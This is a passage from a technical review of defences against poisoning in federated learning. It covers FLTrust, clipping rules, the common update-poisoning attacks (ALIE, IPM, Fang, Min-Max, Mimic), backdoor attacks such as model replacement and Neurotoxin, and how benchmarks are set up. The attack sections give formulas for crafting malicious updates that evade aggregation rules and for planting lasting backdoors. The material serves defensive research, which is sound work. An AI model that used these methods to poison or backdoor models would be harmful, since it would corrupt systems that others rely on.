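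Honest clients can have scores that low. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained the last layer of an image network to recognise sketches, with ten clients and 1,000 root images. Honest clients' scores averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious clients' between 0.16 and 0.29. The malicious clients had poisoned only part of their data, so their updates still partly agreed with the server's. Every client had a positive score in every round, so FLTrust never excluded anyone. When half the clients were malicious, FLTrust cut the malicious clients' share of the average from 50.1% to 26.6% and the backdoor's success rate from 31.3% to 4.0%. The success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped after 50 rounds.

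The backdoor weakened by more than the malicious clients' share, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute partly to the rescaling. Cao and colleagues tested the parts of the rule separately on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, with 20% malicious clients. Without rescaling, an attack that greatly lengthened its updates raised the error rate from 5% to 94%. Without the ReLU, the error rate was 28% even with no attack, because negative scores entered the average. A version that shortened long updates but did not lengthen short ones had an error rate of 6% throughout, compared with 5% or 6% for the full rule, so lengthening made little difference in this test.

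FLTrust uses the server's own update to score and rescale the clients' updates but leaves it out of the average. When Cao and colleagues included it with a score of 1, the error rate rose to 7% without an attack and to 94% under an attack designed against FLTrust. If every client scores 0, the original formula divides by zero, so Perifanis and Pavlidis have the server apply its own update in that case.

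### What FLTrust needs instead of an honest majority

A client's trust score depends only on its own update and the server's, so other clients cannot change it. If nine more clients had sent (−6, 8) in the example, they would all have scored 0 and the aggregate would still be (0.85, 0.30). Adding malicious clients does change the aggregate if their scores are positive. Nine extra clients sending (3, −4) would move it to (0.66, −0.55).

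Cao and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between the trained model and the best possible one "for an arbitrary number of malicious clients". The bound does not depend on that number because the aggregate can never be longer than the server's update or point against it, whoever sends the updates. The proof assumes that the root dataset is drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. The losses of neural networks are not strongly convex.

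The bound is also loose. One term grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks with the square root of the number of root examples. For a network with 1,663,370 parameters and 100 root examples, that term is about 240 times the noise allowed for the gradient in a single direction. A bound of this kind does not rule out a backdoor. When all ten clients were malicious in Perifanis and Pavlidis's test, the backdoor succeeded 50.2% of the time under FLTrust and 54.7% under FedAvg.

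FLTrust needs a good reference, so it depends on an honest server with suitable root data. For MNIST, Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 were enough and that more helped only slightly. A hundred examples are too few to train a good model on their own, since training on the server's data alone gave an error rate of 21%.

Harder tasks may need a larger root dataset. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tested a related rule, BR-DRAG, on photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy fell as the root dataset shrank from 6,000 images to 2,000, because the reference became a worse estimate of the true gradient.

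*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, 2026) tests another related rule, Grad-BANT, which weights updates by their agreement with a reference gradient and penalises length. The test used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 60% of the clients trained on wrong labels. The best accuracy during training was about 84% with anywhere from 100 to 2,000 root images. Accuracy in the last round was also about 84% with 1,500 or more root images, but only 62% to 68% with 1,000 or fewer. With the smaller root datasets, the operator would therefore have to stop training at the right moment to get the best accuracy.

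A larger root dataset helps little if its examples are unrepresentative. Cao and colleagues kept the root dataset at 100 examples but drew a growing share of them from one class. The table shows FLTrust's error rates on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and CIFAR-10 when 20% of the clients are malicious and use an attack originally designed against Krum.

| Root examples from one class | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
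|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 11% | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| 40% | 12% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| 60% | 15% | 90% | 21% | 33% |
| 80% | 16% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With ten classes, an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, the protection failed at a bias that lowered accuracy by only four percentage points without an attack, so an operator who checked only clean accuracy could miss the problem. The loss without an attack can also be larger. *XFED* (2026) found that accuracy on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, fell from 73.9% to 60.2% as the share from one class rose from 10% to 90%.

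In Shestakov and colleagues' tests of Grad-BANT, accuracy fell more when the root dataset lacked some classes than when its images looked different from those in the task. With 1,500 greyscale root images for a task on colour photographs, final accuracy was 83.1%, almost the same as with colour root images. It was 63.6% when the root dataset contained only five of the ten classes, and with two classes accuracy never exceeded 16%.

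A representative root dataset is harder to define when clients' data vary. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that FLTrust may give an honest client a low score simply because its data differ from the server's, and *FL-OA* (2026) treats some mismatch as normal in practice. Even when all clients' data came from one distribution, Shestakov and colleagues found that FLTrust reached only 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack, compared with 91.7% for FedAvg. In Cao and colleagues' test on the same dataset, the gap was two percentage points, so the accuracy lost by using FLTrust depends heavily on the network and training settings.

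### Norm clipping

Norm clipping needs no root data. The server chooses a maximum length *M* and replaces each update *u* with

*u* / max(1, ‖*u*‖/*M*).

Norm clipping leaves updates of length *M* or less unchanged and shortens longer ones to *M* before the server averages them. With a bound of 1, the update (−6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (−0.6, 0.8). It keeps its direction but can now move the mean of *n* updates by at most 1/*n*. In the three-client example, clipping produces the same three vectors as FLTrust's rescaling, but the server weights them equally, so the third client still affects the result, which is (0.33, 0.53).

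*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) studied clipping as a defence against boosted backdoors, in which a malicious client multiplies its update by the number of clients in the round to offset the averaging. Clipping removes most of this boost. An attacker who knows the bound *M* can train a backdoor whose update stays within it even after boosting. With 30 clients per round and *M* = 3, the update before boosting must have a norm of at most 0.1.

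Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with one malicious client in every round. The attacker knew the bound and tried to plant a backdoor that made the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to the clipped updates made the bound of 5 more effective. Sun and colleagues left how to choose the bound as an open problem.

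A clipping bound that works for one model may be useless for another, because the length of an update depends on the number of parameters, the learning rate and the amount of local training. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) tested norm clipping on text. With a bound of 10 on Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time, and with a bound of 15 on Sentiment140 tweets, the success rate was about 43%.

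Lowering the bound can weaken a backdoor, but it also makes the model worse at its ordinary task. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) found both effects when it went below the bound that preserved clean accuracy, and *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports the same trade-off for clipping combined with noise. Once the bound is below the length of every update, lowering it further shortens honest and malicious updates in the same proportion, which slows training without reducing the malicious clients' share of the average.

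The right bound can also change during training. *FTA* (2023) notes that honest updates fluctuate in length when a model starts from random parameters. It recalculates the bound in each round as the average update length, leaving out the longest and shortest updates. FLAME uses the median length for a similar reason. Both methods calculate the bound from the clients' updates, so enough malicious clients can raise it by sending long updates. FLTrust avoids this because the server's own update sets the length.

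### Centred clipping

Norm clipping does nothing about a reversed update of ordinary length. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed clipping each update's distance from a centre *v* instead of its length. The centre is normally the previous round's aggregate. With a clipping radius *τ*, the new aggregate is

*v* + (1/*n*)·Σ (*x*ᵢ − *v*)·min(1, *τ*/‖*x*ᵢ − *v*‖),

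where *x*ᵢ is what client *i* sends. Suppose the previous aggregate was (3, 4) and a malicious client sends (−3, −4). Norm clipping with a bound of 5 would leave this unchanged. Centred clipping with a radius of 5 halves its distance from the centre, so it counts as (0, 0). However many clients are malicious, one clipping step moves the aggregate by at most *τ*.

Clipping leaves every client some influence, which helps when honest updates differ. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST without any attackers, but with half the images from one class and a quarter from another. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy because they learned only those two classes. Centred clipping learned the rare classes too.

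Using the previous aggregate as the centre does not by itself stop attackers who make small changes over many rounds. A malicious client can add a small, constant error that is no larger than the noise in honest gradients. No single round looks suspicious, but the errors all push the model the same way and add up. Karimireddy and colleagues studied methods whose result would be the same if the clients swapped identities between rounds. They proved that on some problems every such method is left with an error proportional to the share of malicious clients and to the variance of the honest gradients, even with unlimited training. Centred clipping alone is such a method, because the previous aggregate contains no record of which client sent which update. Its accuracy dropped substantially under this kind of attack.

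The solution is for each client to send a running average of its own gradients, called momentum:

*m*ᵢ ← (1 − *β*)·*g*ᵢ + *β*·*m*ᵢ.

A *β* closer to 1 gives more weight to earlier rounds. If honest noise in one parameter is typically 1 and an attacker adds an error of 0.5 every round, the noise hides the error in any single round. Averaging 100 independent gradients reduces the noise to about 0.1 but leaves the error at 0.5, so the error stands out. A malicious client can send a false average, but to avoid clipping it must stay close to the honest averages, which are now much closer together. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, centred clipping with momentum came very close to attack-free accuracy against two attacks of this kind. Momentum generally helped the other rules as well.

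The radius raises the same problem as the bound in norm clipping. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that the choice of threshold is the core of any clipping method. Karimireddy and colleagues found similar accuracy with radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, but a radius of 1,000 probably leaves most updates untouched, so the result may reflect the attacks tested more than the rule. Their guarantee covers at most 10% malicious clients and is loose. At that share, it allows the aggregate to be about 20 times as far from the honest mean as honest updates typically are from one another.

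Their theory also assumes that honest clients draw their data from one distribution and that the same clients are malicious throughout. If the malicious clients could change from round to round, the impossibility result would apply to every method, including those that use momentum. Clients must also take part repeatedly, because a phone that joins a single round has no earlier gradients to average.

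## Which attacks are the rules commonly tested against?

Researchers test aggregation rules against a fairly small set of published attacks. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes 15 attacks. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library whose attacks include sign flipping, label flipping, inner product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough". The simplest attacks need only the malicious client's own data. Others need an estimate of what honest clients are sending, and a few also need knowledge of the aggregation rule.

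### Random noise, reversed updates and wrong labels

In the Gaussian attack, a malicious client sends random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues centre the distribution on zero, and a larger variance makes the attack stronger. In a model with more than a million parameters, the update is nearly at right angles to every honest one, because random directions in such a large space almost always are. With a large variance, the attack can wreck a plain mean, but rules that measure length or distance should stop it, and FLTrust would give the update a trust score close to zero.

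*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* tests a milder attack under the same name. The attack fits a normal distribution to the clients' real values for each parameter and draws the malicious value from it, so the result resembles a noisy honest update. It did almost no harm, and in one test on MNIST, Krum's error rate was 13% with the attack and 14% without it.

In sign flipping, the client computes an honest update *g* and sends −*g*, sometimes multiplied by a constant. Without the constant, the update has a normal length, so norm clipping has no effect. FLTrust should give the update a score of 0, and FLAME's clustering should reject it. Krum can distinguish flipped updates from honest ones while the true gradient is long compared with the noise, because flipping an update adds, on average, four times the gradient's squared length to its squared distance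 from an honest one. This difference fades as training converges. If 20% of clients flip their updates, the plain mean shrinks to about 60% of its honest length but keeps its direction, so training slows down.

A rule can lose accuracy even when it discards the flipped update. González and colleagues give an example with honest updates (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9) and a malicious client that sends the negative of their mean, (−4, −5, −6). For each parameter, the trimmed mean removes the malicious value and the highest honest one. It outputs (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), while the honest mean is (4, 5, 6).

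Label flipping is a data-poisoning attack that requires no knowledge of other clients. In the usual version, a malicious client changes each label *l* to *L* − *l* − 1, where *L* is the number of classes, and then trains normally. With ten classes, 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. Other versions assign random labels or one chosen label, and the dynamic version in *FedGraM* (2025) assigns the label to which a substitute model gives the lowest probability. Zhang and colleagues use a targeted version, so their results are hard to compare with results for the untargeted version.

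FoolsGold should stop label flipping by groups of sybils. The coordinate-wise median should also withstand label flipping. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) argues that flipped labels probably produce values on both sides of the honest ones, which leaves the median near the middle. Many papers test only against attacks of this kind. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers and found that 40% used attacks they consider simplistic.

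### "A Little Is Enough"

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, looked for the largest change that would still pass for ordinary variation. Their attack, known as ALIE, assumes that honest clients' values for each parameter follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. All malicious clients send the same value, *z* standard deviations above or below the mean. To choose *z*, the attacker first works out how many honest clients must lie beyond that value for it to become the median:

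*s* = ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋ − *f*

The brackets mean rounding down. The attacker then takes the largest *z* for which

*φ*(*z*) < (*n* − *s*)/*n*,

where *φ*(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than *z* standard deviations above the mean.

In Baruch and colleagues' example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious, which gives *s* = 2, a limit of 0.96 and *z* = 1.75. Suppose the honest values for one parameter have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The malicious clients send 1 − 1.75 = −0.75. If two honest clients sent lower values, the 24 malicious values take places 3 to 26 in the sorted list. The median lies halfway between the 25th and 26th values, so it is −0.75, and the parameter moves the wrong way. The plain mean would be 0.16, which has the right sign.

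The original formula makes *z* slightly too large, because it counts all *n* clients as candidates to lie beyond the malicious value, when only the *n* − *f* honest ones can. Zhang and colleagues use a limit of (*n* − *f* − *s*)/(*n* − *f*), which lowers *z* in the example to about 1.43. The gap is wider with 25 clients, five of them malicious, where the original formula gives 0.47 and the later one gives 0.25. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) use 0.25 in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Two benchmarks can therefore both report results for ALIE even though the attacker in one deviates almost twice as far as the attacker in the other.

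Baruch and colleagues aimed ALIE at the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Its effect on Krum follows from the distances between updates. The average squared distance between two honest updates is twice the total variance, while between an ALIE update and an honest one it is 1 + *z*² times the total variance. When *z* is below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the honest ones, on average, than they are to one another. The malicious updates are also identical, so the zero distances between them lower their Krum scores further.

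The attacker can estimate *μ* and *σ* from the malicious clients' own data if all clients' data come from one distribution. Zhang and colleagues' version computes them from the honest updates, which assumes a better-informed attacker.

Plain averaging dilutes ALIE, so with 24% malicious clients and *z* = 1.5, the mean shifts by only 0.36*σ*. But averaging fails against cruder attacks. Among the robust rules, centred clipping with client momentum is the natural choice against ALIE, because momentum reduces the spread of honest clients' updates.

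### Inner product manipulation

Many robustness guarantees limit the distance between a rule's output and the true gradient. Xie and colleagues point out that training also requires the inner product of the two to be nonnegative. If it is negative, a small gradient descent step using the output increases the loss. Near a solution the true gradient is short, so the output can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

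In inner product manipulation (IPM), every malicious client sends −*ε* times the mean of the honest updates, where *ε* is a positive number the attacker chooses. When *ε* = 1, IPM is the same as the version of sign flipping in González and colleagues' example.

Xie and colleagues aimed the attack at Krum, where it needs a small *ε*, and at the coordinate-wise median, where it needs a large one. In their Krum example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. Each malicious update scores 0.0244 and the best honest one scores 0.0304, so Krum outputs −0.1. A large *ε* shifts the median by putting every malicious value below the honest ones. If three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3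 and two malicious clients send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.1.

IPM reverses the plain mean only when *ε* is greater than (*n* − *f*)/*f*, which is 4 when 20% of clients are malicious. At *ε* = 0.1, a common setting, the mean is 78% as long as the mean of the honest updates alone. As with sign flipping, FLTrust should stop IPM at any *ε*, and FLAME's clustering should too when the honest updates point in similar directions.

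*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both ALIE and IPM as the honest mean plus a multiple *ζ* of an attack vector. The vector is minus the standard deviation of each parameter in ALIE and minus the mean in IPM, so *ζ* = 1.1 in IPM corresponds to *ε* = 0.1. González and colleagues' library includes tuned versions, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM, which search in each round for the multiple that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest mean. These are adaptive attacks because they require access to the rule.

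### The Fang attack

Benchmarks name this attack after Minghong Fang, the first author of *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. For each parameter, the attacker works out whether an honest round would increase or decrease it, and records +1 or −1 in a vector *s*. If *w* is the global model after an honest round and *w*′ the model after an attacked one, the attacker maximises

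*s*ᵀ(*w* − *w*′),

which adds up how far every parameter has moved in the wrong direction.

The solution depends on the rule. Against Krum, the attacker sends the update −*λs*, with *λ* as large as possible while Krum still selects it, and places the other malicious updates nearby to lower that update's score. Against the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker sends values just outside the honest range on the wrong side. In the earlier five-client example, the honest values were 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. If the malicious value is 0.9, the trimmed mean removes 0.9 and 1.6 and outputs 1.13. A value of −5 gave the same output, so a more extreme value gains the attacker nothing and is easier to notice. An attacker who cannot see the honest range can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the malicious clients' own data and send values three to four standard deviations from the mean.

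The update −*λs* points against the honest mean, so FLTrust should give it a score of 0. But comparisons do not always use the original attack. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes a version that subtracts a multiple of the honest mean's signs from the mean itself, so the update can still point partly in the honest direction.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed Min-Max and Min-Sum for attackers who do not know the rule. Their premise is that most rules reject updates that lie far from the honest ones, so an attacker should go as far as possible without standing out. The malicious update is

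*u* = *ḡ* + *γp*,

where *ḡ* is the mean of the honest updates *g*ᵢ and *p* is a fixed harmful direction. This can be the opposite of *ḡ*, minus the standard deviation of each parameter or minus the sign of each parameter in *ḡ*. The attacker looks for the largest *γ* that satisfies one of two limits:

Min-Max: maxᵢ ‖*u* − *g*ᵢ‖ ≤ maxᵢⱼ ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖

Min-Sum: Σᵢ ‖*u* − *g*ᵢ‖² ≤ maxᵢ Σⱼ ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖²

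Under Min-Max, the malicious update can be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Under Min-Sum, the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all honest updates can't exceed the largest such sum for an honest update. Expanding the squares shows that the Min-Sum condition is equivalent to requiring the malicious update to be no farther from the honest mean than the farthest honest update is.

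Suppose four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6, and an attacker wants to lower the parameter. Under Min-Max, the attacker can send a value as low as 1.0, because the greatest distance between two honest values is 0.6. Under Min-Sum, the attacker can go as low as 0.9, because the farthest honest value is 0.35 from the mean of 1.25. Min-Sum allows the lower value here, although Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe it as the stricter limit. Which limit is stricter depends on how the honest updates are arranged.

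Neither value reverses the parameter's movement, because the honest clients mostly agree. *FedReview* (2024) observes that when *p* is the opposite of the mean, the attack rescales the mean and reverses its direction only if *γ* exceeds the mean's length. It finds both attacks ineffective in what it considers practical federated learning, even without a defence, and notes that earlier tests usually used gradients or only a few local steps.

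Published formulas for Min-Sum also differ. In Zhang and colleagues' formula, the limit is the sum of the distances between all pairs of honest clients, which allows a much larger deviation. The formula in *FedGraM* compares the sum of the distances with a single distance, which in the example would rule out even the honest mean. If the code follows the printed formulas, the three papers test different attacks.

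Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed DnC to stop both attacks, and in theory it should. Updates that all deviate in the same harmful direction create variation along that direction, which is where DnC searches for outliers. FoolsGold and CONTRA should also reduce the malicious clients' weight, because those clients all send the same vector, provided that the honest clients' data differ enough for the honest clients to keep their weight.

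### Mimic

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the Mimic attack, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. No rule can filter out the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update. The attack does harm by giving that one client's data extra weight.

Suppose for one parameter five honest clients send 1 and five send −1, so the honest mean is 0. Two malicious clients copy a client that sent 1. There are now seven values of 1 and five of −1, so the median and Krum both output 1, while the plain mean is only 0.17. To do the most damage, the attacker first watches the honest updates for about one pass through the data, finds the direction in which they vary most, and copies a client whose update lies far out in that direction.

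Karimireddy and colleagues designed the Mimic attack to target median-based rules and Krum under non-IID data, since IID data leaves little to exploit. In their MNIST tests with a fifth of the clients malicious, Krum's accuracy was 90% with IID data and 37% with non-IID data.

Their remedy, bucketing, sorts the updates into random groups of *s* and averages each group before applying the rule. The averages differ less than the individual updates, but the share containing a malicious contribution can be up to *s* times as large. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) shows that bucketing is not guaranteed to reduce the differences in every round, because an unlucky grouping can leave them unchanged. It proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each update with the ones closest to it. Centred clipping should also limit the damage, because it leaves every client some influence. FoolsGold would remove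 the copies, but also the honest client they imitate.

### Backdoors

BadNets is the basic backdoor attack. The attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to training images and relabels them, as in the green-car example. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) uses a 5-by-5-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. The attack works because the model can learn an extra association without losing accuracy on ordinary images. It was not designed to evade any aggregation rule. FLAME should remove the malicious updates if the poisoned data make them point in a different direction from the honest ones.

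A distributed backdoor attack (DBA) divides the trigger among the malicious clients. In the same tests, the four parts of the 25-pixel square measure 2 by 2, 2 by 3, 3 by 2 and 3 by 3 pixels. Each client trains on images with only its own part, and the attacker uses the whole trigger on the finished model. Because the clients learn different patterns, their updates should be less alike, which would help them evade FoolsGold and CONTRA. DBA also lengthens the malicious updates, which norm clipping should undo.

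Model replacement, from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, targets plain averaging. Sun and colleagues tested norm clipping against boosted backdoors based on this attack. If *n* clients take part and the server's learning rate is *η*, averaging multiplies each client's update by *η*/*n*. An attacker who has trained a backdoored model *X* from the global model *G* therefore sends (*n*/*η*)(*X* − *G*). The new global model is then *X* plus the honest clients' contribution, which is small once training has nearly converged, so a single round is enough to insert the backdoor. Norm clipping and FLTrust's rescaling should both remove the boost.

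Baruch and colleagues also use ALIE's range, *μ* ± *zσ*, to hide a backdoor. The attacker trains a backdoored model and then moves any parameter outside the range to its nearest edge. With *z* = 0.2 and 24% malicious clients, the trigger worked on nearly all MNIST test images under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, but on only 37% under plain averaging.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which use inputs that are rare in ordinary data. For a model trained on MNIST, these could be digits from ARDIS, a collection of historical handwriting. Few honest clients have such examples, so their updates do little to undo the backdoor. One variant also keeps the update's norm small enough to avoid clipping. None of the rules clearly covers this case, since an honest client with unusual handwriting could send a similar update. FLAME adds noise to counter such updates, but there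 is no proof that this works for neural networks.

Zhang and colleagues designed Neurotoxin to make a backdoor last after the attacker has left. Honest training gradually overwrites a backdoor, but a small share of the parameters accounts for most of the norm of honest gradients. So Neurotoxin changes only parameters that honest clients hardly update, and it limits the norm of its update. In theory, the coordinate-wise median should block it, because most clients send values close to zero for those parameters. FLAME's clustering might also detect the update, because it shares so few active parameters with the others.

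The knowledge column in the table leaves out the global model, which every client has.

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Goal | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | None | Untargeted | The mean has no limit on the length of an update |
| Sign flipping | The client's own honest update | Untargeted | Length does not reveal direction |
| Label flipping | The client's own data | Untargeted or a chosen wrong label | The server cannot see the data |
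| ALIE | Mean and spread of honest updates, or an estimate | Untargeted; also has a backdoor version | Rules tolerate ordinary variation |
| IPM | Mean of honest updates, or an estimate | Untargeted | A small distance does not guarantee the right direction |
| Fang | The rule, or a guess; honest updates, or an estimate | Untargeted | The selection or trimming step of a particular rule |
| Min-Max, Min-Sum | Honest updates, or an estimate | Untargeted | Rules accept anything within the honest spread |
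| Mimic | Honest clients' updates | Untargeted | Rules that follow the majority neglect minority data |
| BadNets | The client's own data | Backdoor | A model can learn a trigger without losing accuracy |
| DBA | Coordination among malicious clients | Backdoor | Partial triggers make malicious updates less alike |
| Model replacement | Number of clients and server learning rate, or an estimate | Backdoor | The mean has no limit on the length of an update |
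| Edge-case backdoor | Examples of rare inputs | Backdoor | Honest clients have little data to correct the error |
| Neurotoxin | Which parameters honest clients rarely change | Lasting backdoor | Honest training does not overwrite those parameters |

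## What set-ups do the benchmarks use, and how far does the set-up decide the result?

How robust an aggregation rule looks depends on the attack, the dataset, how the data is divided among clients, the number of malicious clients, the training algorithm and the rule's own settings. Most papers that propose a rule use their own set-up, so their results are hard to compare. Shared benchmarks test many rules under the same set-up, which makes comparisons within a benchmark fairer, but another benchmark may still give different results.

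### Four shared benchmarks

For their FLPoison benchmark, Zhang and colleagues combined 15 attacks, 17 rules, two datasets, two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, which makes 2,040 settings. They trained LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on MNIST, and the much larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

In *Blades*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) ran about 1,500 trials with six aggregation rules and six untargeted attacks. All clients took part in every round, as in FLPoison. Li and colleagues chose this because a random sample of clients might contain a malicious majority, and research on these rules assumes an honest majority.

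In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) study only backdoors, and their server samples a few clients per round. Some of their data is already divided by person. FEMNIST groups handwritten characters by writer, and the Reddit and Sentiment140 datasets group comments and tweets by user. The attack starts only after the model has learned its task. On CIFAR-10, they trained for 2,000 rounds without attackers and another 300 with the defence switched on. The attack then lasted 300 rounds, and they ran 300 more to measure how long the backdoor survived.

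ByzFL, by González and colleagues, is more a toolkit than a set of results, so its users choose most of the set-up. The table gives some settings from its sample configuration.

| | Zhang and colleagues: FLPoison | Li and colleagues: Blades | González and colleagues: ByzFL | Dao and colleagues: BackFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 15, untargeted and backdoor | 6, untargeted | Sign flipping, label flipping, IPM, ALIE, and tuned versions of the last two | 14, all backdoor |
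| Rules | 17 | 6 | At least 10, plus 4 steps that can precede them | 17 defences |
| Datasets | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Three | MNIST in the sample | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, FEMNIST, Sentiment140, Reddit |
| Clients | 20 or 50, all in every round | All in every round | 10 honest ones in the sample | 100 to 660,120, with 10 to 100 per round |
| Malicious clients | 10%, 20% and 48% in a test of the share | 0 or 5 in a sample configuration | 1 to 4 in the sample, added to the honest ones | 10% of all clients |
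| Partition | IID; Dirichlet with alpha 0.5 | Several degrees of difference between clients | IID, Dirichlet or gamma similarity | Dirichlet with alpha 0.5; by writer or user |
| Training | FedSGD; FedAvg under the name FedOpt | FedSGD and FedAvg | FedSGD and FedAvg | FedAvg |
| Settings of the rules | Mostly from the original papers | Grid search | The user's choice | Mostly from the original papers |
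| FLTrust | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
| FLAME | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CONTRA | No | No | No | No |

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), also by Li, Ngai and Voigt, covers model poisoning but not data poisoning, according to Zhang and colleagues.

None of the four benchmarks includes CONTRA, so the evidence for it comes from papers with their own set-ups. Only FLPoison tests both FLTrust and FLAME. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data, or root dataset, because they think having one contradicts the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

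The benchmarks also differ in how closely their attacks are tailored to the rule being tested. FLPoison uses the version of the Fang attack designed against Krum, so the attack is adaptive when the server uses Krum but not when it uses one of the other 16 rules. The tuned attacks in ByzFL adjust to whichever rule is in use.

### What the original tests left out

Khan and colleagues looked at how 50 papers had tested their defences and identified six common weaknesses:

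- datasets on which even a weak defence looks good,
- clients with nearly identical data,
- training algorithms that converge slowly,
- small federations only,
- simple attacks,
- results for the global model only, with nothing on individual clients or classes.

About half of the papers used IID data, about 40% used FedSGD, and about 40% relied on simple attacks. Only 24% tested a cross-device federation, and 4% reported results per client.

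The figure for datasets is less certain. According to the abstract, about 30% of papers used only MNIST. In the paper's list of the 50 works, six (12%) used only MNIST, and 35 used it alone or with other datasets. MNIST accounts for a little over a quarter of all dataset uses in the list, so the 30% may be a share of uses rather than papers. MNIST was the most common dataset by either measure.

Well-known rules in the list were also first tested on quite different data. Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum on IID data, and Awan and colleagues tested CONTRA on a Dirichlet partition. Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with a single class per client, which is close to ideal for a rule that needs honest clients to differ. Differences between the figures in these papers would therefore partly reflect how the data was split among clients.

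### The same rule on different data

To measure how much such choices matter, Khan and colleagues retested the trimmed mean under several set-ups, each with 20% malicious clients. They used a version of the Fang attack designed for the trimmed mean. The attacker knew the aggregation rule and, by default, the honest clients' updates.

With FedAvg on MNIST, accuracy reportedly fell by less than 1%, although elsewhere the paper gives a fall from 98% to 96%. On FEMNIST it fell from 82% to 66%. The largest drop was 50%, on CIFAR-10, but it is unclear whether that was with FedAvg or FedSGD. Someone who tested only on MNIST would conclude that the trimmed mean had stopped the attack.

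Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. MNIST is easy enough that honest clients send similar updates, so a malicious client can deviate only slightly without standing out. A model that separates the classes by a wide margin can probably also tolerate some error in its parameters without changing its predictions. On harder images, honest updates vary more and small errors do more harm.

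FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, showed the same pattern. It brought an MNIST model back to 91% accuracy, one percentage point below its accuracy before the attack. The repaired models remained 11 points below their pre-attack accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR-10.

These re-tests show that a score on MNIST is a poor predictor of a score on CIFAR-10. They cover only one aggregation rule, so they can't show whether other rules' scores would drop as much or whether the ranking of rules would change.

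### How the experimenter divides the data

Two common ways to make non-IID data are the Dirichlet partition and a method from the paper that introduced the Fang attack. The second method divides the clients into one group per class. Each group receives a share *b* of its own class's images, and the other groups split the rest evenly. Within a group, clients receive images at random. With ten classes, *b* = 0.1 gives IID data and *b* = 0.9 gives each group mostly one class.

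The Fang and Dirichlet partitions both produce non-IID data. In the Fang partition, each honest client shares its mix of classes with a number of others, and all clients hold about the same number of images. In the Dirichlet partition, nearly every client has its own mix, and dataset sizes vary widely. Khan and colleagues consider the Dirichlet partition more realistic because its spread of sizes and classes is more like that of FEMNIST.

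The table gives the trimmed mean's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST in their tests.

| Partition | No attack | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fang, *b* = 0.1 | 89% | 84% |
| Fang, *b* = 0.9 | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.5 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, alpha = 0.1 | 86% | 59% |

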